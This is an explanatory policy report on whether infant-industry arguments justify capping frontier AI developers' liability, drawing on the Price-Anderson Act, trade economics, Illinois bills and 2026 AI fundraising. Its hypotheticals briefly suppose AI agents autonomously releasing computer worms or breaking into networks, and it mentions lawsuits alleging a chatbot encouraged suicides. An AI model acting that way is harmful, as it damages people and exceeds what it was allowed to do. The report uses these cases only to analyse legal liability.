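# Infant-industry arguments for liability caps applied to frontier AI developers

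## What is a liability cap, and what is the infant-industry argument for one?

A liability cap is a statutory limit on the total that a liable party must pay for the harm from one event. If an accident does $50 billion of damage and the cap is $16 billion, the company responsible and its insurers pay $16 billion between them. The victims bear the other $34 billion unless a government chooses to pay it. The best-known American example is the cap for nuclear power, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the time, insurers could offer only part of the coverage that a serious reactor accident might require, and companies were telling legislators that they would probably stay out of the business without some limit.

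Some legislators have proposed bills to limit the liability of frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One argument for these bills, the infant-industry argument, comes from trade policy. It holds that a young industry deserves temporary protection until it can compete on its own. The usual protection is a tariff on imports, but limiting liability also lowers an industry's costs, so people can defend it on the same ground.

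A liability cap limits the total amount that victims can collect, but they can still sue and win. Immunity is stronger because it bars a claim altogether. The usual American example of immunity is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online platforms from liability for the content they host. A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it meets stated conditions, such as complying with a safety standard.

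### The law that applies without a cap

Tort law allows people who have suffered harm to sue whoever wrongfully or dangerously caused it. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, case by case and state by state, though legislatures can change it by statute. Tort law both compensates victims and deters harm. Suppose a $1 million safety test would remove a 1% chance of a $200 million accident. A company that expects to pay for the accident saves $2 million in expected damages by running the test, so it has a reason to do so even if nobody requires it.

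Most claims are for negligence, which makes people liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Everyone owes this duty of care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that AI developers already owe it, without any new statute. Courts judge what is reasonable partly from safety laws and partly from what the rest of the industry does. If a developer skips a test that all its competitors run, the plaintiff has good evidence of negligence.

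Strict liability is harsher because the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large its risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, how valuable the activity is and how common it is in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that training frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks might prove unusually large. However, courts seldom recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous.

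No statute limits the total that an AI developer must pay for one event. Much remains unsettled about how ordinary liability rules apply to harm from AI models. Negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to developers under existing law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Developers might also face products liability, which covers defective products and is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others. That depends on whether software is a product or a service, which no state court has clearly settled. Even if courts treat AI models as products, these rules would not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, or one that has been stolen.

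Negligence law also has gaps. The duty of care covers physical injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer may have no claim against anyone.

If a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, a court may excuse the developer because nobody could have foreseen the misuse. Developers will find that harder to argue now that many of them have warned of such misuse. Still, foreseeability is loosely defined, and state courts have disagreed on a similar question, whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. Judges also sometimes limit liability simply because it would otherwise be enormous, so a developer facing a very large claim might get some relief even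 without a cap.

Courts will answer some of these questions, but slowly, because most viable tort claims settle before judgment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first suits over harm from a chatbot, a federal trial court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the case. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so there was no final ruling. Plaintiffs in a group of suits against OpenAI allege that its chatbot encouraged suicides or, in one case, reinforced the delusions of a man who then killed his mother. Legislatures have resolved a few questions. California, for example, has barred the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

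These gaps matter more because the Trump administration is relying on liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Yet there are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, or on how courts should divide responsibility between the developer and the business that deploys the model. This uncertainty makes a developer's exposure hard to predict and therefore hard to insure, which strengthens the case for a fixed limit. But it also means that some victims would recover little under present law, even without a cap.

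### When the damages exceed what the company has

Even without a cap, a company can pay damages only up to the money it can raise. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company cannot pay a judgment, they lose what they invested, but the victims cannot pursue their other property. A company is judgment-proof when its assets could not cover the full damages a court could award. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm exceeds its assets.

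Let *D* be the damages that a court awards, *A* the company's assets and *I* its insurance. Without a cap, the victims collect at most the smaller of *D* and *A* + *I*. With a statutory cap *C*, they collect at most the smallest of *D*, *C* and *A* + *I*. The cap therefore affects payments only when it is lower than *A* + *I*, and any money it protects is money that the company or its insurers could have paid.

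A company can't lose more than its assets, which also weakens deterrence. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. The cautious release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the more profitable release carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second, but the developer's own expected loss is the same because either accident would bankrupt it. Under strict liability, it has no financial reason to prefer the cautious release.

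Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here because a developer that takes enough care may escape liability entirely and so stay in business. But courts would have to recognise adequate care, which is difficult with a technology this new. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude more generally that tort law cannot give a company a proper financial incentive to prevent harms worth more than the company, so they would add regulation.

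Limited liability also affects who wants a cap. An investor who puts $10 million into a start-up that only builds AI can lose at most $10 million in a catastrophe, whether the damage comes to $5 billion or $5 trillion. A large corporation with other profitable businesses has more to lose, because an accident in one venture could consume the earnings of all the others unless the corporation has managed to isolate that venture in a separate company. General Electric, which had many other businesses to protect, was among the firms considering nuclear power in 1957.

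### The Price-Anderson Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but insurance immediately became an obstacle. A major accident seemed unlikely, but the claims from one could have exhausted all the insurance then available. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in a study for the federal nuclear regulator titled *The Price-Anderson Act*, describe two aims for the law. It was meant to ensure that money would be available to the public after a catastrophe, and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping private firms away.

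Under the original design, reactor operators had to carry $60 million of private insurance, the most they could buy. The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million through a backstop that the statute calls an indemnity. Liability for each accident stopped at the sum of the two, $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Private insurance and the backstop therefore covered everything the industry could owe.

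Congress later changed both halves of this bargain. In 1966 it provided that defendants would waive most of their legal defences after a sufficiently serious accident. A victim would have to prove the injury or damage, the amount of the loss and the causal link to the radioactive release, but not that anyone was at fault. This comes close to strict liability. The Act also channels liability to reactor owners, who must assume responsibility for all damages that courts award to the public, so victims need not work out whether the operator or a valve supplier was at fault.

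The larger change came in 1975, when Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. It required the owners of large reactors to pay into a common fund if an accident anywhere in the country caused more damage than private insurance covered. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident, and they were at most $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the payments could total $400 million. Private insurance had by then risen to $160 million. Together the two made exactly $560 million, so the federal promise had nothing left to cover for large operating reactors.

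| | 1957 | November 1982 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million per site |
| Premiums from all large reactors after an accident | none | $400 million (80 reactors at $5 million) | about $15 billion (95 reactors at about $158 million) |
| Government indemnity for large reactors | $500 million | essentially none | essentially none |
| Cap for one accident | $560 million | $560 million | about $16.3 billion, including a 5% surcharge |

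The 2025 amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the same figures and calculates the total as 95 shares of $165.9 million, surcharge included, plus the $500 million of private insurance. The cap stayed at $560 million between 1957 and 1982 while prices rose, and Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that its value in 2019 dollars fell from about $5 billion to about $1.5 billion. Congress did not raise it substantially until 1988, when it lifted each reactor's share to $63 million.

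Reactor owners would raise nearly all of the $16.3 billion after an accident, and the law limits what they must pay in any one year to $24.7 million per reactor. At that rate, collecting the full sum would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. This arrangement has never been seriously tested. The most expensive accident so far under the Act, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, well within the private insurance of the day. But Arceneaux and colleagues put the damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident above $200 billion, more than twelve times the present American cap for a single accident.

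The 1957 arrangement remains almost unchanged for reactors below 100 megawatts. Under current rules, their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance, the government covers damage above that, and liability is still capped at $560 million.

Supporters thought the cap was necessary because power companies and equipment suppliers testified in 1957, and again when Congress considered extensions, that they would probably not take part without some limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service also calls the limits crucial to the industry's beginnings. Whether the cap was necessary remains disputed. The witnesses stood to gain from it, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Critics regard the Act as an unjustified subsidy that spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents.

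In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) treat nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine, because in both the harm could exceed what any industry could pay. They see a cap as something to offer developers in exchange for rigorous safety documentation, but note that it does nothing to limit the risk of harm itself. Under the Price-Anderson Act, Congress capped reactor owners' liability but required them to buy insurance, waive defences and, later, help pay for one another's accidents. A statute that gave AI developers a cap without such obligations would copy only the part of Price-Anderson that favours the industry.

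### The infant-industry argument in trade policy

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, made an early case for protecting young industries in his *Report on Manufactures* of 1791. He wanted the government to support American workshops in their early years, when they could not yet match established British ones. The German economist Friedrich List developed the idea into a fuller theory in 1841. He wanted to protect only selected industries, and only temporarily, with free trade as the eventual goal. In 1848 John Stuart Mill, who generally opposed protective tariffs, made an exception for young industries, and his endorsement gave the argument its standing among economists who otherwise favoured free trade.

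The argument depends on firms learning by doing. A new steel mill may have high costs because its managers and workers have not made much steel. If cheap imports drive it out of business early, it never gets the practice that would have made it competitive. A temporary tariff keeps it in business while it learns. Consumers pay more for steel in the meantime, but they or their children later benefit from an efficient domestic industry.

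Almost any struggling industry could make this argument, so economists attach two conditions. Mill required that the industry eventually survive without protection. The Irish economist Charles Bastable added that the later benefits must also repay what the protection cost. In The 1991 Project's *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*, the trade economist Panagariya dates Bastable's point to 1887 and notes that Hamilton and Mill had both missed it. The benefits and costs must be compared in present value, which means that a dollar of benefit in the distant future counts for less than a dollar of cost today.

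An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that protection costs the public $10 billion a year for ten years, and that future sums are discounted at 5% a year. That cost has a present value of about $77 billion. If the benefits begin in the eleventh year and last forever, they must be about $6.3 billion a year to repay it. An industry that survives unaided but yields the country only $5 billion a year therefore passes Mill's test but fails Bastable's. Later work has made the test easier to apply to real cases. Melitz (2005) shows that the result depends on how much the industry has to learn, how quickly it learns, and how readily buyers can substitute foreign goods for domestic ones.

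A further difficulty, which matters a great deal for AI, is that if an industry will one day earn enough to repay its early losses, private investors should be willing to carry them without public help, as they do when they fund a company that is years from profit. Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, described an exception. A new industry may repay the community as a whole even though no private capitalist could expect to recover the initial outlay. This can happen when the benefits go to others besides the firm that paid for them, for instance when it trains workers who then leave for a rival. Without some such spillover, the argument for protection is weak, however fast the industry learns.

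### The argument restated for AI developers

A liability cap protects an industry from part of the cost of its accidents, whereas a tariff protects it from competitors. A tariff costs consumers a little on every purchase, while a cap may cost the public nothing for decades until one catastrophe leaves thousands of people with losses that nobody is required to compensate. The expected cost of those losses is an implicit subsidy, because the cap shifts it from the company to others without any payment from a public budget. It counts as a cost in Bastable's comparison even in years without an accident.

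With those changes, the infant-industry argument for capping the liability of frontier AI developers has four premises:

1. Insurers cannot cover the worst losses that frontier AI could cause.
2. Investors will therefore hold back unless the law caps liability.
3. The industry benefits society by more than its investors can capture.
4. The protection will end when the industry matures.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, if insurers could cover the worst losses, developers could buy insurance and pass the price on to their customers, as companies do with most other risks, and a statutory cap would be unnecessary.

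The infant-industry argument assumes that investors will stay away from an industry that can't get insurance. The nuclear industry said this was true of it in 1957. But limited liability already protects investors from losing more than their stake, and people sometimes put large sums into companies with risks that no insurer will cover. If investors would fund frontier AI at the necessary scale without a cap, a cap would not create a new industry. It would only shift part of the cost of accidents onto other people, who would get nothing in exchange.

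The premise about social benefits is meant to show that a shortage of investment would be bad. Suppose an AI industry would earn its investors $10 billion a year before paying for accidents, and would cause $12 billion a year in expected harm. If nobody else benefits, society loses $2 billion a year by having the industry, and investors who had to pay for all the harm would rightly stay away. A cap that moved $5 billion of the harm onto the public would give investors a profit of $3 billion a year, but society would still lose $2 billion. Now suppose the industry also brings $6 billion a year in benefits that it cannot charge for, such as scientific discoveries that anyone may use. Society would gain $4 billion a year from it, but investors facing full liability would still stay away. A cap corrects a mistake only in a case like this, where full liability deters investment that would benefit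 society overall.

van der Merwe and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Liability, and strict liability above all, could discourage developers from work whose benefits to other people outweigh its harms. A cap is not the only remedy, however. Under negligence, Ramakrishnan argues, courts can already take such benefits into account. A developer might release a model that helps a few criminals attack computer networks and helps many more people defend them, and a court could find that the release was reasonable. Investors have less need of a cap against a rule that already makes this allowance, although they may still worry that juries will get it wrong.

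An infant-industry argument depends on the promise that protection will end. Without that promise, Mill's condition fails and the costs in Bastable's comparison have no end date. There must also be a way to check whether the industry has matured. In trade, an industry has matured when its costs match those of its foreign rivals. For liability, a natural equivalent is the point at which insurers have enough experience of claims to cover the risk at a price developers can afford. Price-Anderson gives mixed evidence on whether this happens. Private insurance for a reactor site grew from $60 million to $500 million, and the government's indemnity for large reactors ended within 25 years, but the cap remains, and Congress has repeatedly extended the law, most recently to 2065. Melitz mentions that interest groups may capture the political process that controls protection, which is one reason protection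 in general can be hard to adjust once it exists.

The four premises alone do not justify a cap. The benefits that investors cannot capture must also be large enough to repay the expected cost to victims and taxpayers, which is Bastable's condition, and a cap must work better than the alternatives. Congress could, for example, promise public money for losses above what insurers will cover while keeping the developer liable, or it could subsidise the valuable research directly. Either would put the cost in a public budget, where voters could see it, whereas a cap leaves it with the people who are harmed.

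## What limits on AI developers' liability have been proposed?

Most proposals to limit AI developers' liability are not caps. Politicians, companies and reporters use the terms "exemption", "shield", "waiver" and "safe harbour" almost interchangeably, but victims could receive full compensation or none, depending on the rule.

Suppose a developer's carelessness causes $5 billion of damage, and the developer can afford to pay for all of it. Under ordinary negligence law, it would owe the full $5 billion. A $1 billion cap would leave the victims $4 billion short. Under immunity, the developer would owe nothing. Under a safe harbour, it would owe the full amount unless it had met certain conditions, such as passing an audit. If Congress added a government backstop to the $1 billion cap, taxpayers would cover the remaining $4 billion.

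Legislators can combine these instruments. The Price-Anderson Act originally combined a cap with a backstop. Illinois's SB 3444, the AI bill that drew the most attention, combines a safe harbour with immunity, because a developer that met its conditions would pay nothing for certain very large harms.

### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would protect companies that have trained at least one frontier model. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill would not protect businesses that only build products on another company's model, or developers whose models all fall below both thresholds.

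The protection applies only to "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack with a pathogen that terrorists designed with a model's help could count, as could a computer worm that an AI agent released on its own. But if engineers relied on a model's faulty calculations and their bridge collapsed, killing 150 people, the bill would probably not protect the developer, because nobody created or used such a weapon and humans made the decisions.

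Ordinary law would still apply to smaller harms, which produces an odd result. Imagine that an AI agent breaks into company networks on its own and destroys data, without injuring anyone. The developer was negligent but not reckless, and it has published the documents that the bill requires. It would owe the following amounts:

| Property damage | Ordinary negligence law | With a $1 billion cap | Under SB 3444 |
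|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | nothing |

Under a liability cap, a developer never owes less because an accident was worse, but under SB 3444, an extra $200 million of damage could reduce what the developer owes by $900 million.

The bill also doesn't require that the harm come from a single incident. Suppose that over a year an AI agent wipes the computers of 100,000 small businesses, at a cost of $10,000 each. The total is $1 billion, so the developer could argue that it has immunity from every claim, even though each is small. A court might reject that reading, but the drafters could have ruled it out by counting only harm from a single incident, as a rival Illinois bill does.

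Developers would lose SB 3444's protection if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Proving it usually takes stronger evidence than proving negligence, such as internal messages showing that managers discussed the danger before releasing the model. For the largest harms, the bill would therefore take away negligence claims, which are the only claims victims can be fairly sure of having today.

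Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, raised a related criticism with Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Lior said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. SB 3444 would make state of mind decisive, and Lior expects intent to be very hard to prove in a case involving AI.

### What a developer would have to do in return

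To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release. The protocol would have to outline how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would count as a critical risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

These conditions are easier to meet than they may sound. The developer would choose its own tests and thresholds. It would have to say whether it uses outside evaluators, but could apparently comply by saying it uses none. The duty to follow the protocol covers only the period before release, so a developer that promised to monitor its model for misuse after release but failed to do so might still keep its immunity. A developer could also skip the publication requirements for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any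 material difference from one it had already evaluated.

A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify for immunity by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for general-purpose AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the European code of practice in 2025. Under another clause, a developer could qualify by complying with a substantially similar framework in another state. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but gives them no immunity in return. If California's law counted as similar enough, Illinois would grant immunity for work that developers already had to do.

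Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. His assessment seems right for the harms SB 3444 covers. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the bill would not require insurance or create a fund for victims.

Under an infant-industry argument, protection should end when the industry matures, but the bill has no expiry date and no test of whether developers can now buy insurance. It would stop applying only if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. That could happen soon or never, and the timing would have little to do with whether the industry still needed help.

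### OpenAI, Anthropic and the bill that passed

OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said that approaches like this one reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the company, objected to inconsistent state rules and asked for a federal framework instead. OpenAI also told Munis that it hoped state laws would shape a national framework that would help keep the United States in the lead.

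None of these reasons is about investment. In the statements that Tolomia and Munis report, OpenAI did not argue that investors would stay away without the bill or that insurers had refused to cover its risks. The nuclear industry made both arguments in 1957. The patchwork argument doesn't really support immunity, since Congress could set uniform rules that leave developers fully liable.

Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That description overstates the bill's scope, since ordinary law would still cover smaller harms and reckless conduct, but it is accurate for a negligent developer facing a claim for critical harm.

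Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general within 15 days, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also bar them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these developers, and up to $50,000 from large chatbot providers.

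SB 3261 would require large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children and to report cases in which a child is hurt. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, but the text wouldn't give the child's family a new claim for damages or take away any existing claim. It might help some plaintiffs indirectly, as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

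Neither bill appears to have passed. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate's last recorded action on SB 3444 was to send it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day of its final extended deadline. SB 3261 had the same deadline and was still in the Senate as of 15 May. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists no votes on it. OpenAI's position may also have been shifting. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* read developments in Illinois as a sign that the company had noticed the politics of AI regulation turning against it.

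Illinois legislators passed a third bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is much closer to the bill Anthropic supported than to the one OpenAI supported. The law requires annual outside audits from 2028, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

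These maximum penalties limit only what the state can collect for violations of this statute, so they do not cap a developer's liability to victims. If a developer's negligence caused $5 billion of damage, the victims could still sue for $5 billion. The law also creates no private right of action, so victims can't sue simply because a developer broke the statute, but that does not stop them from suing for negligence.

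SB 315 contains a safe harbour that allows a developer to meet the Illinois requirements by complying with an equivalent federal standard, provided that the standard also requires rigorous outside audits. This spares companies from complying with two sets of similar rules, but does not shield them from claims by people their models harm.

### Safe harbours for certification and disclosure

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a broader safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, such as a claim by the victims of a criminal who used a model to attack a computer network.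 Ball wanted technically competent bodies to set the standards, instead of having judges and juries work them out one lawsuit at a time.

Certification could be far stricter than SB 3444's publication requirements, because someone other than the developer would decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough. But if certifiers competed for developers' fees, they might attract business by being lenient, so the government would need to be willing to withdraw their licences.

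In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. Early drafts would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Supporters presented the bill as a way to raise safety standards without slowing innovation. The legal protection was a reward for joining a voluntary scheme, rather than a way to rescue an industry that cannot raise money.

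Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would limit AI developers' liability when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use their products to serve clients. If a doctor used an AI tool to read a scan and the tool missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice but generally could not sue the developer. The developer would qualify for this protection only if it had published specified information about how the model works and where it fails, and would lose it for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

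Lummis argued that clear rules would encourage innovation and help professionals understand the tools they use. This argument does not depend on the risk of uninsurable catastrophes. The RISE Act would mainly change who pays for ordinary professional errors, such as a doctor missing a tumour. A missed tumour is a terrible loss for one family, but doctors and their insurers routinely handle claims of that size. The Act would do little about a cyberattack that damaged thousands of businesses.

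### Bessent and the liability exemption

On 15 September 2026, the Trump administration publicly opposed a liability exemption for AI developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI labs one, "which is what they are asking for". He called liability the best guarantee of safety and urged members of both houses not to consider a waiver (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

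Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the leading labs to slow down together. The essay proposed that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law, which can punish competitors for agreeing to restrict what they produce (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Such a waiver could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from an antitrust case over a joint safety standard, but it would not change victims' ability to sue if one of their models caused a disaster.

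The day after Bessent's testimony, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators were also considering an antitrust exemption for AI. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not currently believe that a waiver was necessary, although it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

Bessent's accusation has some basis in OpenAI's support for SB 3444, which both Bracken and Wright mention. But SB 3444 was an Illinois state bill that had stalled in May, and Anthropic had opposed it. Neither reporter identifies a request by the labs for a federal exemption from claims over harm. Unless the labs made one privately, Bessent seems to have merged Amodei's antitrust proposal with OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill.

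Bessent repeated the charge on CNBC on 21 September. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he said the government would not absolve the labs of responsibility and take it on itself. This answer rejects both immunity, which would absolve the labs, and a backstop, under which the government would take over their responsibility. Bessent did not discuss a cap that would keep developers liable up to a large fixed sum and require them to insure against it. But the principle that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" would also count against a cap, at least for losses above the limit.

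The infant-industry argument therefore has no obvious supporter in the administration. The administration prefers liability law to new safety rules, but that approach depends on liability being a real threat to developers, and a cap would weaken that threat.

### The November guidance on incident reports

In November the administration reportedly became more accommodating on a narrower question. President Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, in late September. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the task force had used its first public message to tell AI labs to report incidents and to warn that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

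A month later, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. Officials reportedly feared that existing enforcement discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent is a software vendor, and its article relies on an unnamed official. The article also says the meeting took place on a Thursday but dates it to 14 November, which was a Saturday. The report may be broadly right, but its details need confirmation from a stronger source.

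Even if accurate, the guidance concerns penalties that agencies impose, not compensation for victims. Suppose a developer reports that one of its agents broke into a hospital's computers. A federal agency might agree not to fine the developer, but the hospital could still sue for negligence under state law, because an agency's decision not to penalize the developer does not cancel anyone else's claim. If the report became public, it might help the hospital find out what went wrong.

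The guidance would therefore give developers a safe harbour from regulators if they report promptly. Aviation regulators have long offered pilots similar protection so that they will report mistakes before those mistakes cause a crash. There is a good case for the same approach in AI, where a developer may be the only party that knows about a near miss, but that case does not depend on the industry being young or insurance being scarce.

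### Proposals for more liability, and the absence of a cap

Other groups want to increase developers' liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published model bills (drafts that legislators can adapt and introduce) for strict liability and product liability. Munis reports that Weil has also worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to make developers more liable.

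If an AI agent caused $5 billion of damage despite its developer's reasonable precautions, a strict liability rule that covered the accident would make the developer pay, whereas SB 3444 could excuse even a careless developer. A product liability statute could help by settling whether an AI model is a product. Neither a strict liability rule nor a product liability statute would guarantee payment from a developer that lacked the assets to cover the damages.

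Neither Congress nor any American state has enacted a monetary cap on frontier AI developers' total liability, and no foreign example is known. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only their attorneys general can enforce them. The limits on fines in such laws do not restrict damages. Cristian Trout, for example, has proposed combining a cap on AI liability with compulsory insurance.

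The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products allowed member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The replacement directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI, and no longer gives member states that option.

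## Have AI developers raised capital without a cap, and what does that show?

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) raised more than $340 billion in four transactions in 2026. No statute capped their liability for harm caused by their AI models. This is strong evidence against the premise that investors will hold back unless the law caps liability, but how widely it applies depends on why they invested.

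### The record for 2026

| Date | Company | Transaction | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | OpenAI | private funding round | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| 28 May | Anthropic | private funding round (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| 11 June | SpaceX | first public share offering | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| 18 November | Anthropic | first public share offering | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion |

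OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026) announced their own private rounds. Reuters' *Musk's SpaceX raises $75 billion in largest IPO ever* (2026) gives the SpaceX figures, and Manasvi's *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share* (2026) gives the exact total for Anthropic's offering.

Some of this money was conditional or already promised. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud computing companies had committed earlier. Without the $35 billion and the $15 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic still raised about $218 billion.

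Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised. Nvidia sells OpenAI chips and Amazon rents it computing power, so both stood to gain from its growth as suppliers as well as shareholders. SpaceX's offering is the weakest evidence of the four because its buyers were also paying for rockets and satellites. Federal law already provides a partial government backstop for liability from rocket launches.

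The largest technology companies are spending still more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their October forecasts of spending for 2026: $195–205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. These total at least $500 billion, although Microsoft's figure may cover different months because its financial year ends in June. *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%* (罗, 2026) reports that between July and September Alphabet spent $51.4 billion and Microsoft $39.4 billion in cash, both more than double the year before. Most of this pays for data centres and the equipment in them, which also serve products other than frontier models.

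### Anthropic's share offering as a test

Anthropic's November offering comes closest to testing the premise that developers need a cap to raise capital, because its buyers had little reason to expect one. When OpenAI closed its round in March, Illinois was still considering SB 3444, and an optimistic investor could have hoped that other states or Congress would copy it. By November the bill had stalled, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly rejected a liability exemption, and Anthropic itself had opposed the bill.

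Anthropic also warned investors about the risks in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. It said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

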